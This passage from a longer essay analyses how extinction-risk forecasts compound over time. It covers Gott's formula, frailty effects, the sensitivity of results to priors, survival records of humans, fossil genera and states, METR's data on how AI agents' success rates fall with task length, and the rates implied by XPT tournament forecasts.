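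Gott also gives a Bayesian version. He assigns equal prior probability to every order of magnitude of total lifetime, then gives less weight to long lifetimes, because a random moment in a long life would probably be later than the one observed. Something of age a then has probability a/(a + t) of lasting a further time t. For an age of four centuries, this is 4/(4 + t) with t in centuries, the same curve as before.

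Humanity is about 2,000 centuries old, so the formula gives it a risk of only 0.05% in the next century. Counting from the first nuclear weapons in 1945 instead gives 55%. Nothing in the formula determines which starting point to use. Gott says he would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests are there precisely because the marriage is beginning. People who forecast extinction because a dangerous technology has just appeared are in much the same position.

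Gott tested the formula on heads of state and government, and the 95% range was right for 295 of the 312 whose time in office he could settle. But a range can be right about 95% of the time and still be nearly useless. When Gott was 46, the range for his own remaining life was 1.2 to 1,806 years. Ord proves that a forecaster who always predicts that people's remaining years will equal their present age will be too high half the time and too low half the time, even though the prediction is absurd for both infants and the very old. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves granted that Gott's proposal had "a grain of truth" but denied that it had universal predictive power.

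Gott accepts that more information can improve on age alone. Using only Bill Clinton's 127 days in office, the formula predicted that Clinton would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Adding constitutional term limits and the records of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796, and he served 2,795 more. Age alone may be the best guide available when nothing else is known, but forecasters who give a 20% probability of extinction this century claim to know more than humanity's age.

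*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) applies the same mathematics to valuing the distant future when the interest rate centuries from now is unknown. A planner should average the discount factors, meaning the present value of a future dollar under each possible rate, rather than the rates themselves. Compounding shrinks the discount factors for high rates to almost nothing, so the effective rate declines towards the lowest possible one. The calculation for the safe and dangerous worlds is the same, with survival chances in place of discount factors.

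Weitzman's paper also covers rates that drift back very slowly towards a long-run average. The decline then still holds for far-off centuries but fails for more distant millennia. An unknown level of extinction risk that lasted for many centuries before changing would behave the same way.

### Real decline and apparent decline

Demographers call differences in underlying risk *frailty*. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built such differences into life tables, which list death rates by age. The frail tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier on average than the original group. They found that demographers who ignore this underestimate how fast individuals age.

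Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. This pattern can arise even if no individual becomes less likely to reoffend. Suppose that 80% are incorrigible, with a constant hazard of 6% per period, and 20% have reformed, with a constant hazard of 1%. The rate for the whole group starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 periods, because most of the incorrigible have gone back to prison. Vaupel and Yashin warn that policies based on the group's pattern can go wrong when they depend on how individuals respond.

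Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, prove an exact formula that separates the two causes. The change in a group's hazard equals the average change among its surviving members minus the variance of their hazards. In one of their examples, half of a group of childless women are married, with a first-birth rate of 0.5 a year, and half are unmarried, with a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year, but the variance is 0.04, so the rate for the whole group is falling by 0.02 a year. Weitzman's effective interest rate follows the same equation with the average change set to zero.

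When time is counted in whole centuries, surviving one century lowers the forecast risk for the next by the variance of the per-century risk divided by the chance of surviving. With the safe and dangerous worlds, the variance is 0.04 and the chance of surviving is 0.8, so the forecast falls by five percentage points, from 20% to 15%.

Prisoners actually differ in risk, and a researcher could in principle find out who belongs to which group. There is only one humanity, so the spread of risk levels is in the forecaster's beliefs. The same mathematics applies. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that if an item has a constant but unknown failure rate, its predicted failure rate falls with age whatever the prior beliefs about that rate. But the average means something different for humanity. Half of all prisoners may really be low-risk, whereas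 humanity is in either a safe world or a dangerous one. If the world is dangerous, its risk is 40% in the tenth century, just as in the first, and the 50.3% chance of surviving that long reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about which world it is. Forecasters also cannot estimate the spread by counting cases. Ord notes that repeated trials on a single object would distinguish sorting from real improvement, and such trials are possible with AI agents but not with human extinction.

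The forecast can therefore fall even as the danger rises. Suppose the risk in the dangerous world goes up from 40% in the first century to 50% in the second. After one safe century, the probability of being in the dangerous world is 37.5%, so the forecast is 37.5% of 50%, or 18.8%, which is lower than the original 20%. A government would be wrong to take this fall as proof that its safety policies worked.

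Successful precautions can also be mistaken for failures. Vaupel and Yashin describe how success in saving children can look like failure in treating the old, because more frail people live to old age. Suppose precautions halve the dangerous world's risk to 20% for one century and then lapse. Survival is then weaker evidence of a safe world, because humanity would probably have survived in the dangerous one too, and the forecast risk for the next century is 17.8% instead of 15%. The precautions were still worthwhile, because they raised the chance of surviving the first century from 80% to 90%.

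### How much depends on belief near zero

The choice of prior matters enormously, and a forecast of 20% does little to settle it. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a formula that covers a whole family of priors. If frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible bell or slope of positive values, with mean 1, then

S(t) = (1 + γH(t))^(−1/γ)

where H(t) is the cumulative hazard of an average case and γ is the variance of frailty. Setting γ to 1 gives the exponential prior. In the table, a wider version has γ = 4, so that the standard deviation is twice the mean. Every row has a 20% risk in the first century and assumes that the true level never changes.

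| Beliefs about the level of risk | Risk in second century | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 20% | 10.7% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 10% or 30%, equally likely | 18.8% | 19% | 1 in 75,000 |
| Uniform hazard rate, risk up to 37% | 18.6% | 21% | 2.2% |
| Exponential | 16.7% | 29% | 3.8% |
| Gamma with γ = 4 | 11% | 50.5% | 29% |
| 0% or 40%, equally likely | 15% | 50.3% | 50% |

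The second and third rows are nearly the same for the first ten centuries, but over a hundred centuries the uniform prior gives a chance of survival about 1,600 times as high, because it includes risks close to zero while the other prior goes no lower than 10%. A civilisation is unlikely to last t centuries unless its hazard rate is below roughly 1/t, so its chance of lasting that long is close to the probability the forecaster gives to rates below that. For a hundred centuries, this rate is about 1% per century. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to a perfectly safe world and 99% to one with a 20.2% risk per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about 1%, some 50 million times the compounded figure.

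Surviving a few centuries does little to correct a mistaken belief about a low extinction risk. Ten safe centuries are strong evidence against a risk of 40% per century, at which they would occur only 0.6% of the time. But they would occur 90% of the time at a risk of 1% and 99.9% of the time at 0.01%. A forecaster who began by considering those last two levels equally likely would end with 52.5% on the lower one. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 4 in 100,000 at the 1% risk and 90% at the 0.01% risk. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries can therefore rule out a 1% risk from dangers that have been present throughout, but it provides almost no information about dangers that appeared in the last hundred years.

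Other fields face the same sensitivity. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman finds that even an infinitesimal probability of discount rates near zero can push the expected harm from climate change towards infinity. Small credences have a similar effect on the expected value of the future. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) ask how long a detectable signal from an alien civilisation is likely to last. They assume that the probability of a lifetime L falls as L^(−α) between one year and a billion years. At 95% probability, the upper limit on a detected signal's lifetime is around a billion years if α = 1, but less than 20 years if α = 3. They argue that α should be above 1 because long-lasting transmitters need more energy, but they have no data on alien transmitters to measure it.

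A uniform prior meant to express ignorance can imply very different chances of survival, depending on how many separate threats the forecaster counts. *Universal Doomsday* begins with a uniform prior over the fraction of civilisations that survive to become large, which gives each civilisation a 50% chance. It then supposes that there are N independent threats and applies a uniform prior to the fraction surviving each one. The chance of surviving them all is 1/2^N, which is about 3% for five threats and 0.1% for ten.

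The same paper compares two priors over the number of threats when half of civilisations survive each threat. One makes large numbers of threats extremely improbable, and the other gives them a little more weight. Under the paper's formulas, both give our civilisation about a 40% chance of long-term survival, though the paper prints about 80%. It then treats us as random observers from the whole universe and takes into account that our civilisation has not yet grown large. If large civilisations were common, most observers would live in one, so our being in a small one favours a universe in which few civilisations survive. If large civilisations are a billion times as populous as small ones, the chance of survival falls to about 2% under the first prior and 4 in a million under the second. This reasoning about observers is controversial, and the paper's authors disagree about an assumption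 that would cancel its effect. The two answers differ only because the priors give different weights to large numbers of threats, and nobody has measured what those weights should be.

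## Records of how long species, states and AI runs last

Records of past lifetimes can rule out some levels of risk, whatever the forecaster's prior. Humanity's own record bears most directly on human extinction, but it contains only one lifetime, which hasn't ended.

### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. They left out nuclear weapons, man-made climate change and other dangers caused by humans. A survival record covers all natural hazards, including any that nobody has thought of, which would be missed by adding up separate estimates for asteroids, eruptions and so on.

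"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" derives two ceilings on the yearly extinction rate from humanity's 200,000-year record. At a constant rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper treats that rate as an almost certain ceiling. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would have been 10%, and the paper treats that rate as a ceiling with modest confidence. The two ceilings correspond to risks of 0.7% and about 0.1% per century. The 10% is the chance of surviving that long at the given rate, and calculating the chance that the true rate is below the ceiling would also require a prior.

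An older starting date gives a lower ceiling:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Ceiling per year, modest confidence | Ceiling per year, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

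The last row deserves less trust than the first because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo* has lost several species, including the Neanderthals. One of the mammal extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is above the genus's modest-confidence ceiling but far below both ceilings in the first row.

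The method works even if the rate varied. The ceiling then applies to the average rate over the whole record, and it still holds today as long as natural risk is no higher now than that average.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody could have done this calculation if humanity had died out early, so a long record might reflect luck that every observer must have had. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding to the model the time a species takes to become capable of dating its own fossils. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small. Even when the step would normally take billions of years, the near-certain ceiling rises by a factor of about 1.2 and the modest ceiling by less than 2.

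The correction for survivorship bias is small because species that survived by luck would usually have short records. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, while science typically took a million years to appear. The rare species that developed science before dying out would have done so in about 1,000 years, so a 200,000-year record would still be very surprising.

The argument fails if science takes a fixed time to develop and that time is close to 200,000 years, because only the years after it would then count as evidence. If that time were 195,000 years, the remaining 5,000 years would give a modest-confidence ceiling of 4.5% per century, about forty times the original.

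The paper argues that such a rigid timetable is implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 485 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Someone who accepts that much luck in survival has little reason to rule out a lucky early start for science. The paper also notes that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas the general shift to modern behaviour in Europe and western Asia happened about 45,000 years ago. This makes a fixed timetable hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that science could have come 100,000 years sooner.

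Evidence from outside our own species gives similar results. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions fit this pattern less well. One recent estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, a rate nearly as high as the near-certain ceiling and five times the modest one. Most of these eruptions evidently don't cause human extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

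### Dangers that have grown

The ceilings apply only to dangers that have not grown. Natural disease may now be more dangerous, for instance, because it can spread by aeroplane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if natural disease now carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk at least fourteenfold. The record sets no ceiling on the risk from nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds puts the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times the near-certain ceiling.

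Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that the inference from deep history is flawed even for natural hazards, and that their risk may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. He thinks natural pandemics, near-Earth objects and space weather could all pose large risks. A violent solar storm would have done little harm to hunter-gatherers, but could cut off the electricity that billions of people now depend on.

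The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Baum writes about global catastrophe, which includes the collapse of civilisation, and he leaves open how important collapse is relative to extinction. States have existed for only about 5,000 of the 200,000 years, so most of the record contains no civilisation that could have collapsed. Despite his criticism, the upper limit on extinction risk still holds for hazards that kill people directly, provided people are no more vulnerable to them than their ancestors were. The limit is not evidence that modern supply chains would survive an eruption.

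### Fossil species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justified their constant rate partly by the fossil record. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a "law of constant extinction", which holds that a lineage's chance of dying out in the next interval doesn't depend on its age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains the test, which is to plot the proportion of lineages surviving to each age on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means the risk is constant, known as Type II survivorship. If the line steepens with age (Type I), the risk rises, and if it flattens (Type III), the risk falls.

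Later studies have found all three shapes. *Origins of Biodiversity* attributes the disagreement to the quality of fossil databases, to how researchers define species and genera, and to the possibility that lineages behave differently in a crisis. Two studies that estimated the Weibull parameter k support the last explanation. For dinosaurs over the whole Late Cretaceous, *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* estimates k at 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.30, which is consistent with constant risk. For the ten million years before the asteroid, when dinosaurs were in decline, the estimate is 1.48 and the whole interval is above 1, so older species were at higher risk. Risk can therefore look constant over a whole record even if it rises with age during periods of decline.

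*Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* has a similar result. The researchers detected no effect of age in stable periods, but they estimated a k of 9.2 during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian. Their evidence for constant risk in stable periods is weak, because their estimate of k before the crisis was 2.3, with an interval of 0.6 to 4.7, which is compatible with falling, constant or steeply rising risk.

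Marine genera usually show the reverse pattern, with older genera more likely to survive an extinction event. Genera might become tougher with age, or the fragile ones might die first, as frailty theory predicts. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) simulated the fossil record across 84 extinction events to find out how much the early loss of fragile genera alone could explain, in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*. They gave every genus a fixed toughness at birth, made each event kill the weakest, and took the numbers of births and deaths from the real data.

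This version explained 25% of the variation in survival, but it made old genera too likely to survive, because any genus that had survived a big event was certain to survive every smaller one. The team then added random luck at each event. With the size of this luck as the only fitted parameter, the model explained 64% of the variation, and about 57% of the simulated extinctions were due to bad luck. Finally, the team let toughness grow or shrink steadily with age, which barely improved the fit.

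A falling extinction rate in this record is not evidence that genera become safer as they age. Tikhonov and colleagues tested for a trend shared by all genera, so extinction risk could still have fallen with age for some genera and risen for others.

### States and empires

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifetimes fitted an exponential curve, the pattern expected under a constant hazard. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires. Their average duration was 298 years and their median 210, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with that average predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve, detected no departure from the exponential (p = 0.71). The test is somewhat lenient here because Ciliberti took the average from the same data, but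 a stricter version would probably give the same result.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible causes. Even on this account, states age much less than people do. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and it doesn't level off after youth.

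The evidence for ageing depends on a shortage of states that died young, and the shortage might be in the records. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and historians may call a brief regime a revolution instead of a state. England's republican Commonwealth lasted eleven years. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, modelled this by assuming that states face a constant hazard λₛ but enter the database with a probability that grows with their lifetime t. The recorded lifetimes then follow

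f(t) ∝ (1 − e^(−λₚt)) × e^(−λₛt)

where λₚ sets how quickly a state becomes noticeable. The first factor removes short-lived states and the second is ordinary exponential survival, so the curve has a peak even though no state ages.

Wand compared the two models by their AIC, a score of how well a model fits given its number of parameters. In MOROS, the main database of state lifetimes, the ageing model scored better by only about 1.1 points, a negligible difference. It did slightly better in Seshat, a second database, but Seshat's compilers mostly sampled at hundred-year intervals and could easily have missed short-lived states. The lifetimes alone therefore can't show whether states age or the databases are missing short-lived ones. Searching for short-lived states that the databases omit would be a better test.

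Recorded lifespans also depend on how states are defined and which ones are included. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, notes that an end date can mark a full collapse, a change of dynasty, or a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire but count every Chinese dynasty separately. Elam and Venice are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, but Kemp excluded both from MOROS because their dates or their status as states were too doubtful. Excluding a few very long-lived states makes the risk at high ages look greater.

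Two papers by Tony Harper reach opposite conclusions from the same lifetimes, those of 87 agrarian civilisations from an earlier collection by Kemp. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, he counted the survivors at regular intervals, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the counts and concluded that the risk was a constant 0.35% a year. (He gives the half-life as 82 years, but that rate implies 198.) In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, he plotted the lifetimes in fifty-year steps, saw the curve fall steeply after about 1,000 years and concluded that civilisations age.

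The papers differ because the first treats the final point on the graph as an outlier, while the second treats the final drop as the finding. Any finite group produces such a drop, because the logarithm of the number surviving falls without limit when the last member dies. On the second paper's fitted curve, only one or two of the 87 lasted beyond 1,000 years. The same curve gives a median lifetime of about 240 years, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported half-life of 840 years. The constant-risk reading is better supported.

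| Study | Sample | Method | Shape of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Exponential fit | Constant, average life about 220 years |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five millennia | Exponential fit and Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Constant, average life 298 years |
| Harper, first reading | 87 civilisations, 3000 BCE to 1000 CE | Straight line through log survivors | Constant, 0.35% a year |
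| Harper, second reading | The same 87 | Shape of the survivorship graph | Rises with age |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 premodern states, checked against Seshat | Comparison of survival models | Rises for two centuries, then constant |
| Wand | The same databases | Constant hazard with missing short-lived states | Constant |

Except for Harper's second reading, these studies agree that the risk to old states is roughly constant. The three exponential fits put it between 29% and 37% per century, but their samples overlap because Kemp built his earlier collection on Arbesman's. The resemblance to a 20% extinction forecast is a coincidence. When an empire falls, its people usually live on under other rulers, and humanity has outlived every empire on the list.

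### AI agents as a test case

Researchers can run the same trial many times with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and recorded how long each took a human. The agents succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and should complete a quarter of tasks twice as long. Under this model, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's study, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.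 Ord thought this was close enough given the noise in the data, but he had not run a formal test and asked for one.

Human success declined more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, which would imply 6% at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI at correcting their mistakes. He also said the slow decline could come from combining results from strong and weak workers, and noted in a footnote that combining easy and hard tasks could likewise slow the decline in the AI curves.

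In early 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and obtained a k of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts this and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a hazard that falls during each task and a mix of tasks of differing difficulty can produce the same curve of success against task length. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. If the curve across tasks is a Weibull with a given k, the hazard within each task could have that k or any higher one, including values above 1, which would mean the hazard rises during the task.

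Researchers can measure how much tasks differ in difficulty by running an agent on each task more than once and checking how often the results agree. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs at tasks of a certain length. If all the tasks are equally hard, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time.

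To get from there to the hazard, Zhao uses the fact that succeeding twice means surviving twice the cumulative hazard. The rate of double success at length t must then equal the rate of single success at some longer length, where the cumulative hazard is twice as large. For a within-task Weibull hazard,

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the single-run curve. Suppose an agent succeeds twice in 30% of one-hour tasks. If its single-run success rate falls to 30% at two hours, the hazard is constant. If it falls to 30% only at four hours, k is 0.5 and the hazard declines within each task. If it gets there at 85 minutes, k is 2 and the hazard rises.

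Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model's 95% interval contained only declining hazards, so the repeated runs provide no evidence for the decline that the Weibull fits had suggested. For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals contained only rising hazards. The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way gave that result, but none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks with directly measured human times.

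These results hold only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, the tasks will seem to differ in difficulty more than they do, which biases the result towards a rising hazard. The intervals for the five strongest models, and for the five in the newer release, came from pairs of runs launched in different batches, which reduces this problem. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, the choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort that spread, and METR's S-shaped curve must describe the single-run data correctly.

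Drawing conclusions about what happens during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Otherwise, the rising hazard might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao suggests testing this by running the same task at several lengths.

These records illustrate how to infer the way a hazard changes over time. An AI agent's failure rate at programming tasks can't be used to estimate the size of any extinction risk, and humanity has only one history, so there are no repeated runs to compare.

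### How far the human record reaches

Compounding has a measured basis for natural dangers. If the risk were at the near-certain ceiling, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving these dangers for another 10,000 years, and at the modest-confidence ceiling the chance would be 89%. The true chances should be higher, because these are ceilings on the risk. Over a million years, the same ceilings would allow survival chances as low as about 1 in 10^30 and 1 in 100,000, so the 200,000-year record offers little reassurance about much longer periods.

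The record also limits how much of a high extinction risk could be natural. If the risk this century is 20%, natural dangers that haven't grown can account for at most about 3% of the hazard.

Newer dangers have much shorter records. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which implies with modest confidence that the extinction risk from them is at most 2.8% a year, or 94% per century. A risk of 20% per century would fit that record well, as would a risk of zero. There is no survival record or set of repeated trials for AI advanced enough to threaten extinction, so estimates of that risk have to come from people's judgement.

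## Forecasts of extinction and the rates they imply

One of the most thorough attempts to collect forecasts of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers.

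Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the forecasting tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, then in mixed groups, and finally after seeing other groups' forecasts and arguments. They could revise at each stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the task. Prizes rewarded accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used "reciprocal scoring" for later dates, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

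*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median expert gave 6%. The tournament counted a fall to below 5,000 people as extinction. The median expert also gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The priority models use the same round number for existential risk, but most catastrophes that meet the tournament's definition would leave billions of survivors.

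Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for three dates:

| Median forecast of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all causes | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, AI only | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, AI only | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and may know each other's views.

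### From two dates to a rate

Two forecasts for different dates imply a risk for the years between them. If P₁ is the chance of extinction by the earlier date and P₂ the chance by the later one, n years afterwards, the average yearly risk in the interval is

1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/n)

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100, which implies survival chances of 99.7% and 99%. Dividing 99% by 99.7% gives a 99.3% chance that a civilisation that reaches 2050 will also reach 2100. The risk over those fifty years is therefore 0.70%, which is equivalent to 0.0141% a year, or 1.4% per century.

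Clancy uses this formula for pandemics, counting seven years from 2023 to 2030. Applied to the extinction forecasts, it gives these yearly rates:

| Implied risk per year | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all causes | 0.0014% | 0.0145% | 0.0141% |
| Superforecasters, AI only | 0.000014% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI experts, AI only | 0.0029% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

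None of the rows has a constant rate throughout. A constant rate that reached the AI experts' 3% by 2100 would give 0.28% by 2030, but they gave 0.02%. After 2030, two of the rows are roughly constant. The superforecasters' rate for all causes barely changes, and the AI experts' rate falls by a little more than a quarter. The superforecasters' AI rate, however, rises a hundredfold after 2030 and nearly fivefold again after 2050.

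A Weibull curve that starts in 2023 doesn't fit the AI forecasts either. To fit the experts' forecasts, k would have to be about 3 between 2030 and 2050 and about 1 afterwards. Their forecasts better match a danger that starts late and then stays roughly level, which makes sense if they thought AI capable of causing extinction did not yet exist.

Anyone compounding these forecasts must therefore choose which interval's rate to extend. If the superforecasters' AI extinction rate for the years to 2030 continued for the next 10,000 years, humanity would have a 0.14% chance of dying out from AI in that time, compared with 50% if their rate for 2050 to 2100 applied throughout.

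### How much the medians can bear

The close match between 0.0145% and 0.0141% is partly luck. Clancy gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.55% to 1.23% for the superforecasters' median of 1% by 2100. Even if the figure for 2050 is exactly right, that interval implies a rate between 0.005% and 0.019% a year after 2050, so the rate could fall by up to two-thirds or rise by up to a third.

A preference for round numbers can also distort the implied yearly rates. To represent the most pessimistic experts on engineered pandemics, Clancy read their forecasts from the charts as 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After some adjustments, these imply a yearly risk of 0.75%, then 0.34%, then 0.64%. He suggests that such forecasters may believe the dangerous period has already begun. That could explain the high risk at the start, but not why it halves and then nearly doubles. It seems more likely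 that the pattern comes from people's preference for numbers like 5, 10 and 25.

The risk that median forecasts imply between two dates may match no forecaster's view, because the median forecaster for 2050 may be a different person from the median forecaster for 2100. Suppose three people put the probability of extinction by 2050 at 0%, 1% and 2%, and by 2100 at 5%, 1% and 2%. The medians are 1% and 2%, which imply a risk of about 1% between 2050 and 2100. But the first person expects a 5% risk in those fifty years, and the other two expect none.

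The medians for separate dangers also don't add up to the median for all of them. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters total about 0.47% by 2100, less than half of the 1% they gave when asked directly about extinction from any cause. This needn't be a mistake. If three forecasters each put 1% on a different danger and nothing on the others, the median for every danger is zero, even though all three put the total risk at 1%. Subtracting the AI row from the all-causes row therefore would not give a meaningful rate for everything else.

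The smallest forecasts are the least informative. If humanity is still here in 2030, forecasts of one in a million and one in ten thousand will earn almost exactly the same accuracy score, even though the second risk is 100 times the first. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be rewarded for accuracy. A superforecaster who entered 0.001% instead of 0.0001% for AI by 2030 would raise the first rate in the table tenfold and change the next by only 3%. I would put little weight on the first column, except as evidence that nearly everyone thought the near-term risk was much lower than the later risk.

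### Forecasts that reach past 2100

A survey after the tournament asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the median among 23 experts was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200.

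The same formula gives a risk for the twenty-second century alone of 2.0% for the superforecasters and 1.1% for the experts. The experts' yearly rate falls steeply, since their 6% risk by 2100 comes to 0.08% a year even if it is spread over the whole period from 2023, compared with 0.011% a year in the following century. Rounding can't account for the fall, because forecasts of 5.5% by 2100 and 7.5% by 2200 would still imply a drop of more than two-thirds. Whether the superforecasters' yearly rate rises or falls depends on when the danger starts. Their 1% risk by 2100 implies a lower yearly rate than the next century's if it is spread over the whole period, but a higher one if it all comes after 2070.

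Few surveys cover two dates so far apart, and 23 experts is a small group. Still, these experts' forecasts imply that the rate falls after 2100, while compounding assumes it stays constant. A constant rate that produced 6% by 2100 would give 13% by 2200, but the experts forecast 7%.

### Ord's two estimates

Ord also gives estimates for two horizons. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six over the next hundred years and one in two over humanity's entire future. The second estimate rules out a constant rate, because any constant rate above zero would compound to certainty over an unlimited future.

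The first century accounts for 0.18 of a total cumulative hazard of 0.69. A constant risk of one in six per century would reach that total in 3.8 centuries, and every century after that would have to be perfectly safe. The two estimates fix the total hazard but not how it is spread over later centuries, so they also fit a hazard that shrinks by 26% each century forever, which would put the risk in the second century at 12.6%.

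Ord's description is closest to the first of these curves. In episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that the present dangerous period could last only "a handful of centuries", during which humanity either fails or lowers the risk.

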